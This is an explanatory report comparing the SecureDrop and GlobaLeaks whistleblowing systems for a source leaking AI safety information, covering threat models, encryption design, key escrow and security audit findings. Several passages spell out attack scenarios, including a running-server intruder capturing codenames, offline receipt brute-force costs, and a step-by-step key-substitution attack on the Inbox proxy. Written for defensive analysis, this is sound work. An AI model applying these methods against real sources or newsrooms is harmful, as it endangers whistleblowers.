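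According to SecureDrop's threat model, readable submissions may remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours after upload, until a daily restart clears it. Anyone who gains control of the server while it is running may therefore be able to recover uploads made since the last restart, as well as watch new ones arrive.

A careful source can avoid this by encrypting the report with the Submission Key before uploading it. The server then stores the file as it received it. The developers believe that few sources do this, and the encryption software it requires may look odd on the researcher's computer. It also doesn't protect the newspaper's replies.

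Encryption leaves the author's name in the file's properties and any hidden watermark intact. The journalist has to remove metadata after opening the file. If the AI developer gives each reader a slightly different copy, anyone who later obtains the file may be able to tell whose copy it was.

SecureDrop's developers say that the application does not store the source's IP address or details of their browser and computer. It keeps the date and time of each source's newest message and deletes the previous timestamp when a new message arrives.

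### The reply and the return visit

A journalist reads the report and replies to ask which version of the model the test covered. The journalist's software encrypts the reply with the researcher's public key, and also with the newsroom's so that colleagues can read it. The server stores the encrypted reply.

When the researcher logs in again, the server uses the codename to unlock their private key, decrypts the reply and displays it. A reply is readable on the server each time the researcher opens it, whereas a submission is readable only around the time of upload. The researcher should delete replies after reading them. The session ends when they log out or after two hours of inactivity. The site then suggests using Tor Browser's "New Identity" button, which restarts the browser and clears what is left of the session.

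SecureDrop has no address for notifying the researcher, so the researcher has to keep checking for replies. Each visit is another Tor connection that someone may notice, so a patient source might prefer a few visits from different cafés to daily visits from the same one.

### Two servers in the newspaper's own building

SecureDrop receives reports on a machine called the Application Server, which runs one onion service for sources and another for staff. Staff need a secret token just to connect to theirs. Journalists now work through a separate app, and the staff site, formerly the Journalist Interface, is called the Admin Interface in some parts of the documentation but still has its old name in others.

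The Monitor Server runs alongside the Application Server, checks it for signs of intrusion and emails encrypted alerts to the administrator. A dedicated firewall separates both servers from the newspaper's office network. SecureDrop's developers estimate that the hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. Installation takes an administrator at least a day, and the developers recommend setting aside a week to finish and test it. Training a group of journalists to use the system well takes at least another day.

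With SecureDrop's current design, a newspaper has to own its server, although renting one from a cloud company would be easier. A court could order the cloud company to hand over the data without the newspaper knowing, and the company's staff could access submissions in readable form. For the same reason, several organisations cannot share one instance. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an end-to-end encrypted replacement, partly so that newsrooms can use cloud hosting safely.

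### Opening the file: from an air gap to isolated virtual machines

A newsroom that accepts files from strangers will eventually receive malware, so until recently SecureDrop used an air gap. A journalist downloaded the encrypted submission on one laptop, copied it to an encrypted USB drive and carried the drive to a second laptop, the Secure Viewing Station, which never went online. The journalist could decrypt and read the submission only on this second laptop, which held the private Submission Key. It ran Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick. An older SecureDrop glossary recommends physically removing the laptop's hard drive and network cards.

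The air gap makes it very hard for malware to send anything out, but it offers less protection inside the machine. According to SecureDrop's own comparison, the USB stick holding the private key might also hold files from several sources. A malicious document that exploited a flaw in the PDF viewer could reach all of them, and might then get data out on a USB drive or by getting the journalist to scan a QR code. Updates also had to arrive by USB drive, so newsrooms could leave known flaws unpatched for months.

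The SecureDrop Workstation replaces both laptops with one. It runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into virtual machines called qubes, which behave like separate computers. legoktm (2025), in *RightsCon*, reports that the Workstation became generally available in 2024 after a pilot phase and was being rolled out to every newsroom that uses SecureDrop.

Journalists on the Workstation now use the SecureDrop Inbox app, which replaced the SecureDrop Client in spring 2026 after a rewrite that began in July 2025. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming* describes the Client as a prototype whose design had made new features slow to build. The Inbox can search the text of messages, and the developers tested it with 1,500 sources, compared with the few hundred the Client had handled.

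| Qube | Role | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| sd-proxy | Exchanges data with the newsroom's server | Through Tor |
| sd-app | Runs the Inbox and holds decrypted messages and files | None |
| sd-gpg | Holds the private Submission Key | None |
| Disposable viewer | Opens a file and is destroyed when the journalist closes it | None |
| sd-devices | Passes files to printers and USB drives | None |

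To read the researcher's report, the journalist unlocks the laptop's encrypted disk, logs in and starts the Inbox. The app downloads messages automatically but files only on request. When the journalist requests the report, the app fetches the encrypted file through sd-proxy and uses sd-gpg to decrypt it. The journalist then double-clicks the report to open it in a disposable viewer, which has no access to the key, the other submissions or the internet. The journalist can print from the Inbox but not from the viewer, and by default cannot copy text from the viewer into another qube. These restrictions are inconvenient, but they close off routes that malware could use.

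The Workstation limits how much a malicious file can reach and installs updates before the journalist can log in to SecureDrop, but it lacks the Secure Viewing Station's physical separation from the internet. An attacker who combined a flaw in the file viewer with one in Qubes or in Xen, the software that keeps the qubes apart, could send stolen material out over the laptop's internet connection. With the Secure Viewing Station, the attacker would still need a USB drive or an unwary journalist to get the material out.

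The trade-off is probably worthwhile for most newsrooms. Breaking out of a qube is difficult, while opening a stranger's PDF in an out-of-date viewer is a common mistake. A tip is also useless if reading it is so tedious that the journalist puts it off.

In both arrangements, all journalists' accounts open the same inbox, and the same private key decrypts every submission. The researcher can address a message to the paper's AI reporter, but every colleague with an account can read it. The developers recommend that one to three journalists check the inbox regularly. According to Femmer and Sesterhenn, a thief who takes one unlocked Workstation could obtain the key and compromise the sources on every Workstation.

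### What the threat model takes for granted

SecureDrop's published threat model remains the project's main statement of the conditions the system needs to work, though it is still labeled as covering version 0.3. A separate document covers the Workstation.

SecureDrop's developers assume that the source acts reasonably, follows the instructions, has genuine copies of Tor Browser or Tails, and has reached the genuine site. They also assume that the source's computer is free of malware, which fails if the source uses a work laptop with monitoring software.

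The journalists, administrators and whoever installs the system must also act in good faith and follow the guidelines. Their computers, the devices that generate their login codes, the servers, the firewall and any USB drives must be free of malware. In the older arrangement, the Secure Viewing Station must also stay offline.

SecureDrop's developers assume that the organisation running it wants to protect its sources, will accept documents whatever they contain, and can trust the people with physical access to the servers. They also assume it is prepared to resist demands to unmask sources, block submissions or hand over material, even in encrypted form. Software cannot enforce any of this. A newspaper whose owner has invested in the AI company concerned could configure SecureDrop perfectly and still give in when the company's lawyers write to it.

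The remaining assumptions are technical. The model relies on 4,096-bit RSA encryption, scrypt, Tor and its onion services, and the security of Tails, Ubuntu and the other underlying software. Femmer and Sesterhenn object that the model does not state Tor's assumptions or list SecureDrop's developers among the people who could do harm.

The auditors' main criticism concerns administrators. A journalist can check whether a source is telling the truth, but hardly anyone in a newsroom could tell if the administrator had installed a malicious package. Someone could also threaten the administrator, who has more power over the system than anyone else. The auditors recommend requiring two people for sensitive changes, and the project has said it will revise the threat model.

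The threat model also sorts attackers by ability. A state can record traffic on a large scale, tamper with hardware and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. A large corporation, the category an AI developer would fall into, has limited access to network traffic and relies on known flaws. That assumption may understate the abilities of a developer whose own AI models are good at finding new flaws.

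### What each attacker obtains

Someone watching the researcher's connection can see the Tor traffic but can't read the report. According to the threat model, such an observer might recognise a visit to SecureDrop from the size of the requests, but this would be very difficult. An observer who can monitor the whole internet could try traffic correlation, or look for people who read about SecureDrop shortly before using Tor, but couldn't read the report either.

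A thief who unplugs and takes the Application Server gets encrypted submissions and replies, hashed codenames, and the time of each source's last message. The private Submission Key is not stored on the server, so the thief cannot decrypt the submissions without also taking an unlocked Workstation. A thief who takes the server while it is still running may get more, depending on what is in its memory.

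The disk also contains the private key for the newspaper's onion address. With it, the burglar could set up a copy of the site at the same address and wait for sources to return. If a source typed in their codename, the burglar could use it to unlock that source's replies on the stolen disk. A newsroom that loses a server therefore needs to abandon the address and warn its sources publicly, since it has no other way to reach them.

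An intruder who takes control of the server and leaves it running does more damage. Suppose the researcher uploads the report on Monday, the intruder gets in on Thursday, and the researcher logs in on Friday to read a reply and send a second file. Monday's report is safe, because the server encrypted it and has since cleared its memory. On Friday, the intruder captures the codename, the reply and the second file, all in readable form.

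The intruder still does not learn the researcher's IP address, but the messages may identify the researcher, for instance by mentioning a meeting that four people attended. An intruder who controls the server can also forge a reply asking which team the researcher works on, because journalists do not cryptographically sign their replies. The researcher has no technical way to detect the forgery, and should be wary of any message that asks for identifying details the story does not need.

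Anyone can submit a malicious file, including an AI developer that suspects a leak. A successful attack on the Secure Viewing Station could expose the private key and other sources' documents, though the attacker would still have to get them across the air gap. On the Workstation, the malware can read only the file it came in, unless it also breaks out of its qube.

A court can obtain any records the newspaper holds unless the newspaper successfully challenges the order. Because the newspaper has the private key, a judge could order it to produce the report and the researcher's messages in readable form, along with the time of the latest message. The AI developer could compare that time with its own logs. The records would not include the researcher's name unless the researcher wrote it down or the report reveals it.

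A court might also order the newspaper to change the server so that it secretly records what sources type. If the newspaper complied, its administrator could see the same codenames, replies and new files as an intruder on the running server. SecureDrop's main safeguard is that the order has to go to the newspaper, which can contest it. The developers leave legal threats out of their list of technical countermeasures because the danger depends heavily on the country and its politics.

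The newspaper can reduce what it has to surrender by deleting conversations from the server once it has dealt with them, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop Inbox offers new features, improvements* recommends. The Inbox then deletes its own copies the next time it synchronises. The newspaper has to delete conversations routinely, because destroying material after an order arrives may be a crime.

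## How GlobaLeaks handles reports and encryption keys

GlobaLeaks runs on a single Linux server, and sources can use it from an ordinary browser. It is therefore simpler for both sources and recipients than SecureDrop, which uses two servers and a special laptop. It also has case-management features for regulators and companies. Whistleblowing Solutions, an Italian social enterprise, owns GlobaLeaks. Version 5.0.101 was current in autumn 2026.

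### One report, from questionnaire to reply

Suppose the researcher with the failed safety test writes to a regulator that runs GlobaLeaks. The regulator's site may offer several channels. GlobaLeaks' *User interface* explains that each channel has its own recipients, questionnaire and deletion date. The researcher's choice of channel therefore determines who reads the report. The regulator could have one channel for dangerous model behaviour and another for security breaches. Only some of the officials would then see each report, unlike with SecureDrop's shared inbox.

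The researcher then fills in a questionnaire, which the regulator can write itself. Structured answers help an official judge a report from a stranger, but they can also identify the source. If 150 people could have leaked the document, a compulsory question about the source's job might narrow that group to five.

The researcher can attach files or record a voice message. The browser disguises the voice before uploading it by splitting the sound into frequency bands and rebuilding it without the original pitch. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* rates this as only moderate protection against a skilled attacker, because the disguised recording keeps the speaker's pace and rhythm.

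When the researcher submits the report, the site displays a 16-digit receipt. The researcher has to copy it immediately, because the site shows it only once and the regulator cannot replace it, according to GlobaLeaks' *Reporting*. The developers chose this format because a number that looks like a phone number is easy to hide. International phone numbers have at most 15 digits, but many payment card numbers have 16, so the receipt could also pass for a card number.

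The server notifies recipients by email when a report arrives. GlobaLeaks' *Glossary* specifies that these emails contain no sensitive information, but the mail provider can still see when they were sent. By default, the emails go through systems that GlobaLeaks' developers provide for users and testers. The developers suggest that organisations consider other mail systems for live use.

A recipient who opens the report sees when the source submitted it, whether they used Tor Browser and whether they have read the latest update, as GlobaLeaks' *Access the list of the existing reports* describes. The recipient can post a question as a comment. The source returns to the site, enters the receipt, reads the question and answers it or uploads another file. The two can keep corresponding after the recipient marks the case as closed, until the report expires and the server deletes it. Reports expire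 after 90 days by default, but recipients can extend this period.

Attachments may contain malware. GlobaLeaks has a built-in viewer for PDFs, images and a few other formats, but its developers intend the viewer for low-risk projects or sources the recipient already trusts. Otherwise, they recommend exporting the report and opening it on a permanently offline computer. The recipient has to supply that computer, whereas SecureDrop's Workstation opens every file in an isolated virtual machine. GlobaLeaks leaves metadata in files by default because the metadata may be part of the evidence.

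### A key pair for every user and every report

GlobaLeaks creates a separate key pair for each report, whereas SecureDrop encrypts all of a newsroom's submissions with one public key. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* describes how the server shares each report's private key among the people entitled to read that report.

Suppose two officials, Anna and Ben, receive reports on the researcher's channel. When each official first logs in and chooses a password, the server creates a key pair and encrypts the private key with a secret derived from that password. It stores the encrypted private keys, which nobody can use without the passwords. An official who has never logged in has no keys, so they cannot receive reports.

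When the researcher submits the report, the server carries out these steps:

1. It generates the receipt and a key pair for the researcher, and encrypts the researcher's private key with a secret derived from the receipt.
2. It generates another key pair for the report.
3. It encrypts the answers, attachments and associated metadata with the report's public key.
4. It makes three copies of the report's private key and encrypts one with Anna's public key, one with Ben's and one with the researcher's.

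To read the report, Anna enters her password, which unlocks her private key. The private key unlocks her copy of the report's key, which decrypts the report. The researcher's receipt works the same way. If Anna later grants a third official access, the server presumably only needs to make one more encrypted copy of the report's key, without changing the files.

The server derives the secrets with Argon2id, a deliberately slow function like SecureDrop's scrypt. Each derivation takes 128 MB of memory and about one second. GlobaLeaks encrypts data with Libsodium, a widely used open-source library. According to NewReleases' version notes, it has also padded stored messages and files since version 5.0.86 to hide their original size. The padding adds about 5% to a file. A thief could therefore no longer match an encrypted file to a known document by its exact length, but could still find an approximate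 match.

A source has even more reason to keep a GlobaLeaks receipt hidden than a SecureDrop codename, because the receipt unlocks the key to the whole report, while the codename opens only the replies.

### What recovery and escrow keys open

The server cannot unlock an official's reports without the official's password. Each official can print a personal recovery key that opens the account if they forget the password. The server keeps an encrypted copy of this key so the official can retrieve it while logged in.

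An organisation can also switch on key escrow, which gives an administrator a master key. The server then encrypts a copy of every user's private key so that the master key can unlock it. An administrator with the master key can reset Anna's password without her losing access to her reports, and can give other administrators the same power.

The administrator could also use the escrow key to read the reports. GlobaLeaks' developers acknowledge this, and they recommend escrow as a safeguard against lost passwords but advise against it where only the recipients should have access. Their threat model describes administrators as trusted people without direct access to reports, which is hard to reconcile with an administrator holding the escrow key.

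Escrow makes sense for a regulator, which must not lose access to an investigation file because an official has left or died. But it also means the source must trust more people, including an administrator who may work for an outside IT contractor. The questionnaire does not show whether escrow is on. The developers ask organisations to state this in their privacy policy, so a cautious source should check there first.

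Even without escrow, an administrator can create users and decide which of them receive a channel's reports. A dishonest administrator could therefore add an accomplice to receive new reports, though the encryption keys would still protect existing ones.

### Where the report is readable

GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* calls communication "encrypted end-to-end with the GlobaLeaks platform". One of those ends is the server, so most specialists would call this encryption in transit. The server receives answers and files in readable form, then encrypts them with the report's key. It encrypts temporary upload files with keys that it holds only in memory, so that no readable copy reaches the disk.

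The server also handles readable text whenever someone opens the report. For each request from a logged-in user, it briefly decrypts that user's private key. Between requests, the key stays encrypted with a session key that only the user's browser keeps.

The server generates the receipt, so the receipt is also readable there, at least briefly. According to NewReleases' notes, version 5.0.94 shortened the time the readable receipt stays in memory, following auditors' suggestions. The notes for the earlier version 5.0.44, which moved password hashing to the user's browser, do not mention receipts.

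These details matter most if an intruder takes control of the running server. With SecureDrop, the report the researcher sent on Monday was safe from an intruder who arrived on Thursday. On a GlobaLeaks server, it would be safe only until Anna or Ben next logged in. If Anna logged in on Friday, the intruder could capture her private key as the server used it, then decrypt Monday's report and every other report she could read.

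A thief who takes a switched-off GlobaLeaks server gets much less, because the reports are encrypted and the thief has to guess a password or a receipt to open them.

### The cost of guessing a receipt

A random 16-digit number has 10¹⁶ possible values, or

16 × log₂ 10 = 16 × 3.32 ≈ 53.2 bits

of entropy. SecureDrop's seven-word codename has about 90.5 bits, which makes roughly 170 billion times as many possible codenames as receipts.

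An online attacker has to try receipts on the regulator's live site. The server slows down logins once a site exceeds a threshold, which by default is ten a minute according to the documentation, although the setting's name refers to ten an hour. Guessing is impractical even at the faster rate. An attacker who bypassed the limit and made 1,000 guesses a second against 1,000 active reports would still need about 320 years on average to open one.

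An attacker who has stolen the database can make unlimited guesses offline, though each one requires a run of Argon2id. Because sources share a salt, as with SecureDrop, the attacker can test each guess against every report at once. With *r* reports in the database, opening any one of them takes about 10¹⁶/(*r* + 1) guesses on average, compared with 5 × 10¹⁵ for a particular report.

| Attacker | Average time for one particular report | Average time for any one of 1,000 reports |
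|---|---|---|
| Online, 10 guesses a minute | 950 million years | 1.9 million years |
| Offline, 10,000 processor cores, 1 guess a second each | 16,000 years | 32 years |
| Offline, 100,000 AI chips, 500 guesses a second each | 3.2 years | 2.3 days |

The last row is a rough estimate. Sixteen passes over 128 MB move about 6 GB of data through a chip's memory, so a data-centre AI chip that moves 3 TB a second could test about 500 receipts a second. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the attack would cost around $5.6 billion against a particular report and $11 million against a random one.

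Few organisations have that much hardware, but the largest AI developers do. A developer would still have to steal the database first, which is a serious crime. Even then, a random report from a general regulator would probably concern some other company. The result would be more worrying for a site that took reports only about AI developers. A few more digits would fix the problem, since guessing takes ten times the computation with each digit added.

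Default deletion after 90 days limits how many receipts a thief can attack at once, but it doesn't protect data the thief has already copied. The officials' passwords may be an easier target. GlobaLeaks requires at least 12 characters of several kinds, but people choose predictable passwords even under such rules, and one official's password opens every report that official can read.

### Tor or an ordinary browser

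The operator of a GlobaLeaks instance can offer an onion service, an ordinary HTTPS site or both, and can require sources to use Tor Browser. The site tells visitors which kind of connection they have. GlobaLeaks' developers call a source "anonymous" if they use Tor Browser and follow good practice, and "confidential" if they use an ordinary browser.

The regulator's server receives the researcher's IP address only when the researcher connects over HTTPS. GlobaLeaks avoids logging data that could identify a source, but it applies some limits per IP address, so it has to handle the address at least temporarily.

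Relying on HTTPS is particularly risky on an employer's laptop. Many companies install their own security certificates on staff computers, which lets them decrypt and inspect web traffic. According to the threat model, anyone who can issue replacement certificates could read a submission. A newer safeguard in GlobaLeaks ties each session to a private key that stays in the browser, so an attacker who copies a session ID from a proxy's log cannot take over the session. The safeguard does not hide the submission's text from a proxy that can decrypt the traffic.

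An observer may also be able to tell sources, recipients and administrators apart by the patterns in their encrypted traffic. The developers offer no protection against this beyond suggesting that users disguise their Tor traffic. They also discourage operators from putting another company's proxy in front of the server, which many organisations do to speed up their websites.

GlobaLeaks reduces the traces left on the researcher's computer. The web address stays the same throughout a submission, so the browser's history shows only a visit to the homepage, and the site instructs browsers not to store its pages. This may hide the submission from a colleague who glances at the history, but forensic software might still find traces of it. An operator can also block certain networks, and the developers suggest using this to stop employees reporting from their workplace. An AI company with an internal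 GlobaLeaks site could block its office network to keep staff from leaving evidence in its logs.

A different drawback for Tor users is that they have to leave JavaScript on, because the GlobaLeaks site is a program that runs in the browser. SecureDrop asks sources to turn JavaScript off.

### Serving sources who will not install anything

The GlobaLeaks threat model sorts users and organisations by type, whereas SecureDrop's sorts attackers by ability. The GlobaLeaks model describes four typical projects and suggests settings for each. It suggests that a media outlet, a company's compliance department and a human rights group should give sources anonymity through Tor, and that a citizens' initiative collecting reports on less dangerous subjects may accept ordinary browsers to make reporting easier.

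SecureDrop's developers, by contrast, assume that every source wants to remain anonymous even to someone who examines their computer, and that every source will get Tor Browser. The stricter design benefits people who fit that description, but someone with ten minutes to report a problem at work may give up.

Using an ordinary browser can also help protect a source. Someone who visits a regulator's general website this way does not stand out when an employer searches for Tor users, unlike the five employees in the earlier example. The employer's logs might still show the site's name, so this works best when the same address also has pages that many employees read for ordinary reasons.

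The sources who most need Tor may submit over ordinary HTTPS instead because it is easier. An AI researcher may not know that the developer's security team can read HTTPS traffic on a company laptop, and the form works just as well without Tor. An operator who expects reports from staff at AI developers would do better to require Tor, or at least to make the warning hard to miss.

Every configuration of GlobaLeaks requires trustworthy recipients, and the threat model assumes that they act in good faith. GlobaLeaks cannot protect sources who tell their friends about the report, who have a surveillance device at home, or who submit a document that only they have opened. It does not secure files once a recipient has downloaded them.

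The developers also suggest that a company or public body treat an anonymous submission as a tip-off, which it may follow up, and have a duty to respond only to formal reports from people who give their names. A source can start anonymously and add a name later, but cannot then withdraw it. Under such a policy, the researcher might have to choose between anonymity and a guaranteed response.

### Tools for regulators and companies

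One GlobaLeaks server can host several organisations, known as tenants, each with its own site, users and rules. A ministry could run a server for all its agencies, or a service provider could run one for hundreds of companies. An administrator of the main site can enter any tenant's administration panel with one click. Every tenant therefore has to trust the host, and a flaw in the separation between tenants could expose all of them. Version 5.0.93 strengthened that separation on auditors' advice, according to NewReleases' notes on that version, and version 5.0.94 did so again.

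GlobaLeaks' *Additional users* lists the roles of analyst and custodian in addition to administrator and recipient. The custodian controls access to the names of sources who chose to give them. A recipient who wants to know who sent a report must write a justification, which the custodian can accept or reject. The encryption documentation mentions no separate key for names, so this control appears to depend on the software enforcing it.

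A custodian gives the source confidentiality, not anonymity. This is still useful, because most misuse of a name inside an organisation probably starts with someone who can look it up too easily. A custodian cannot help if the source's name also appears in an attached file.

Recipients can also hide details within a report. Before Ben shows the safety test to an outside expert, Anna could mask a paragraph that names the five people on the team. She can reverse the masking or permanently redact the passage for everyone. Administrators can use an audit log to supervise what users do on the site.

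Officials can also enter reports made by phone or in person. The server then produces a one-time code, which the whistleblower uses to log in and receive a permanent code that the official has not seen. The whistleblower can then check what the official wrote and continue in writing.

European law may require more than this. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) interprets the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive as requiring systems to accept reports only from people entitled to use them, enforce deadlines and keep auditable records. It argues that existing tools usually meet only some of these requirements, though its abstract does not name GlobaLeaks. GlobaLeaks has reminders and logs, but anyone who finds a public site can submit a report. The paper proposes enrolling entitled people first and giving them pseudonyms for their reports. If an AI company's staff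 used such a system, it would have to keep enrolment records reliably separate from reports, because the records could otherwise help identify who made a report.

### Who uses GlobaLeaks

The GlobaLeaks project reports that more than 30,000 organisations have used its software, according to its entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance registry. The Alliance last evaluated the software in June 2026. The public bodies listed in the entry include the Italian defence ministry and anti-corruption authorities in Italy, Valencia and Madagascar. Barcelona's city council opened an anti-corruption channel in 2017, which the activist group Xnet built with GlobaLeaks and Tor. Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, launched its national platform in 2018.

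The press-freedom organisation Free Press Unlimited set up Publeaks in the Netherlands in September 2013 for a consortium of newsrooms. Its roughly 20 members, including many of the country's biggest media organisations, share one GlobaLeaks project. Free Press Unlimited later copied the model in Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Mali. Individual newsrooms also use the software. *GlobaLeaks*, a slide deck published by the Milan student group POuL, lists Le Monde, Radio France and WIRED among them.

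NGOs use GlobaLeaks to investigate and to give advice. WildLeaks, which opened in early 2014, collects reports of wildlife and forest crime, and one of its investigations featured in the Netflix documentary *The Ivory Game*. Transparency International's Estonian branch runs an instance for its legal advice centre. Its guide, *How to use GlobaLeaks platform?*, tells sources that they don't need to register and can return with their 16-digit code.

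No known GlobaLeaks instance is dedicated to AI safety disclosures. An employee of an AI company could still send documents to a newsroom that uses the software, but would have to explain the technical background to recipients who mostly cover other subjects.

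## What independent security audits found

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks protect a source only if the code does what its developers describe. Both projects publish their code, but few sources could check it. The best outside evidence comes from security audits, in which hired specialists try to break the software and report the flaws they find. Together, the two projects have had at least 16 audits since 2013. In June 2026, auditors used commercial AI models to read all of GlobaLeaks' code for about $3,140 and confirmed 29 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit.

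### How an audit works

The auditors and their client first agree on the scope, the parts of the system to examine. In a white-box audit, the client hands over the source code, the documentation and usually a working copy to attack. In a black-box audit, the auditors start with only what an outsider could see. Auditors read any available code, run automated tools and try out attacks. Their report describes each flaw, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and the developers normally get it before the public does. Some clients also arrange a retest, in which the auditors check the fixes.

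An audit's scope limits what can be concluded from it. In its *GlobaLeaks Security Assessment* (2018), Subgraph examined general security and GlobaLeaks' then-new multi-tenant feature. It reported two minor flaws and considered the separation between tenants adequate. ISGroup's *Surface Analysis and Network Penetration Test* (2024) covered only the network perimeter, where the testers found an exposed administrative interface. Neither audit provides much evidence about the application's current security.

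Auditors also leave out software that the system depends on. Femmer and Sesterhenn, who audited SecureDrop's Inbox for X41 D-Sec in February 2026, did not look for new flaws in Qubes OS or in Electron, the framework behind the app. The June 2026 review of GlobaLeaks excluded the running of Tor, the hosting and each organisation's own installation. A flaw in any of these could hurt a source as much as one in the audited code.

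Auditors also have little time. iSEC Partners (2015) gave two consultants two weeks to review a year of changes to SecureDrop, with a third helping for free in the second week. X41's audit took 16 person-days. 7ASecurity's 2024 audit took 52 working days, the longest of any SecureDrop audit with a published figure.

Outside funders often pay for these audits. The Open Technology Fund (OTF), a US-backed supporter of internet freedom tools, funded 7ASecurity's audit and both of iSEC's reviews of SecureDrop. *iSEC reviews SecureDrop* (Leon, 2015) describes the earlier of the two reviews. OTF also funded the 2014 audit of GlobaLeaks announced in *Least Authority performs security audit of GlobaLeaks* (Hornby, 2014). The New York Times paid Trail of Bits to examine the SecureDrop Workstation, according to *SecureDrop Workstation Gets Post-Audit Security Refresh* (Vumetric, 2021). Whistleblowing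 Solutions, which owns GlobaLeaks, sponsored ISGroup's work in 2024 and 2026. A firm that hopes for repeat business has some reason to be gentle, so it matters whether the client publishes the full report, including any unfixed flaws.

A "medium" severity rating from X41 is not equivalent to one from ISGroup, because the firms use different scales. X41 uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 high, and 9 or above critical. ISGroup uses its own scale in the 2026 review because it thinks a single generic score leaves out too much of what matters in whistleblowing software, such as a source's confidentiality.

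An audit's scope also affects its severity ratings. Femmer and Sesterhenn assigned no severity to the fact that SecureDrop's server handles submissions in readable form, because the server was outside their scope.

| Year | Software | Auditor | Scope and main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | SecureDrop | University of Washington researchers and Bruce Schneier | First audit, which led to many changes |
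| 2013 | SecureDrop | Cure53 | Web application and server; several medium flaws |
| 2014 | SecureDrop | iSEC Partners | Pre-release of version 0.3 |
| 2015 | SecureDrop | iSEC Partners | Changes since 2014; one medium, two low, seven informational |
| 2018 | SecureDrop Workstation | Include Security | New design based on Qubes OS |
| 2021 (published) | SecureDrop Workstation | Trail of Bits | One high-risk flaw that could let an attacker plant files; no direct break-in from the internet |
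| 2024 | SecureDrop server | 7ASecurity | One medium, two low, 15 hardening recommendations |
| 2026 | SecureDrop Inbox and Workstation | X41 D-Sec | One medium, three low, 21 notes |
| 2013 | GlobaLeaks | iSEC Partners | Architecture |
| 2013 | GlobaLeaks | Cure53 | Web security |
| 2014 | GlobaLeaks | Least Authority | Source code |
| 2018 | GlobaLeaks | Subgraph | Shared servers and general security; two minor flaws |
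| 2019 | GlobaLeaks | Radically Open Security | Encryption, shared servers and general security; 24 findings |
| 2022 | GlobaLeaks | Radically Open Security | Server code, browser code and advice to users; 26 findings |
| 2024 | GlobaLeaks | ISGroup | Network perimeter only; one high finding on an exposed administrative interface |
| 2026 | GlobaLeaks | ISGroup | All published code, read with AI models; 29 vulnerabilities |

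The early entries come mainly from the projects' own accounts, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop undergoes second security audit* and GlobaLeaks' *Security audits*. They are mostly of historical interest because both teams have since rewritten large parts of their software.

Some problems recur. *Pentest-Report SecureDrop 12.2013* (Heiderich, K. and Fäßler, 2013) reported that the SecureDrop server's firewall let traffic out, and 7ASecurity's testers again found the firewall too permissive in 2024. Auditors also miss flaws. The Foundation's own engineers found one in 2017 that was already three years old, according to The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017), so it was present during iSEC's 2015 review.

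A published report can also be incomplete. iSEC's 2015 report had one of its ten issues blacked out because the flaw was in another project's software. Newsrooms could read about the other nine, but the unredacted report was not published until nearly six months later, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Publishing the unredacted SecureDrop 0.3.4 audit report*.

### The SecureDrop server in 2024

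Seven auditors from 7ASecurity examined the SecureDrop server in May and June 2024, with access to its code, documentation and test servers. *Pentest Report* (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) lists three vulnerabilities.

The medium-severity flaw let an administrator see another administrator's two-factor QR code by changing a number in the web address. Anyone who scans that code can generate that administrator's login codes, but would still need the password to log in. One of the two low-severity flaws let a malicious website log users out. The other let any program on the server read or change its small Redis database without a password. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, version 2.10.0 fixed all three flaws, and 7ASecurity confirmed the fixes.

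The likely consequences of a break-in are clearer from the 15 hardening recommendations, which would make an attack harder but do not fix directly exploitable flaws. The auditors showed that the server's firewall allowed the Redis account to fetch a web page from the open internet, outside Tor. An intruder who had taken over the web application, through which every readable submission passes, might therefore use Redis to send documents out. The auditors also extracted the contents of a small system file from the server by hiding them in DNS requests.

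The SecureDrop servers' disks were not encrypted. SecureDrop writes only encrypted submissions to disk, but when the operating system runs short of memory, it can move unencrypted data from memory to disk. Aranguren and colleagues describe an attacker who deliberately fills the memory, cuts the power and reads the data left on the disk. They present this as a scenario to guard against and do not report carrying it out.

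The server also accepted "11 11 11 11 11 11 11" as a seven-word passphrase for a journalist's account if someone bypassed the page that generates random words. The developers fixed this. 7ASecurity (2024) reports that one other recommendation, protection against attackers who flood the onion service with requests, was partly implemented. The other 13 of the 15 recommendations were still open when the firm finished.

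The auditors also tried to answer 12 questions about privacy, such as whether the software tracks users, contains a backdoor or deliberately weakens its encryption. They marked ten of them "Unclear", which presumably means they found no evidence of a problem but couldn't rule one out. That caution is reasonable, because a skilled insider could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake.

A tampered SecureDrop release would reach every newsroom that installed it. The maintainers build releases on their own laptops, which meets only the lowest of three levels in SLSA, a framework for judging how well a project protects its software on the way to users. Higher levels require a separate build service that signs a record of how it made each release. In 2026, Femmer and Sesterhenn found that some code changes lacked signatures and that 12 of the 30 signing keys they could retrieve had expired.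 The Foundation replied that users should check the signature on each finished release, not on every change. That check protects against a swapped download, but not against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's laptop before the release is signed.

### The Inbox and its proxy

X41 D-Sec audited a pre-release version of the Inbox that journalists now use, which was then about 20,000 lines of new code. The auditors initially counted one medium-severity and three low-severity flaws. Freedom of the Press Foundation counts 21 additional notes on weaknesses that do not directly affect security. In its *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026), X41 considered none of the vulnerabilities easy to exploit.

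The medium-severity flaw and one of the low-severity ones both require an attacker to have taken over sd-proxy, the virtual machine that connects the journalist's laptop to the newsroom's server. The server doesn't sign its responses, so the Inbox accepted whatever sd-proxy passed on. The attacker could therefore delete or alter the Inbox's copies of material without the journalist doing anything.

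They could also read the journalist's replies, as follows:

1. The attacker tells the Inbox that the source's record has changed, so the Inbox requests a new copy.
2. The attacker replaces the source's public key in that copy with their own.
3. The journalist writes to the source, and the Inbox encrypts the reply with the attacker's key.
4. The attacker reads the reply, encrypts it again with the source's real key and sends it on.

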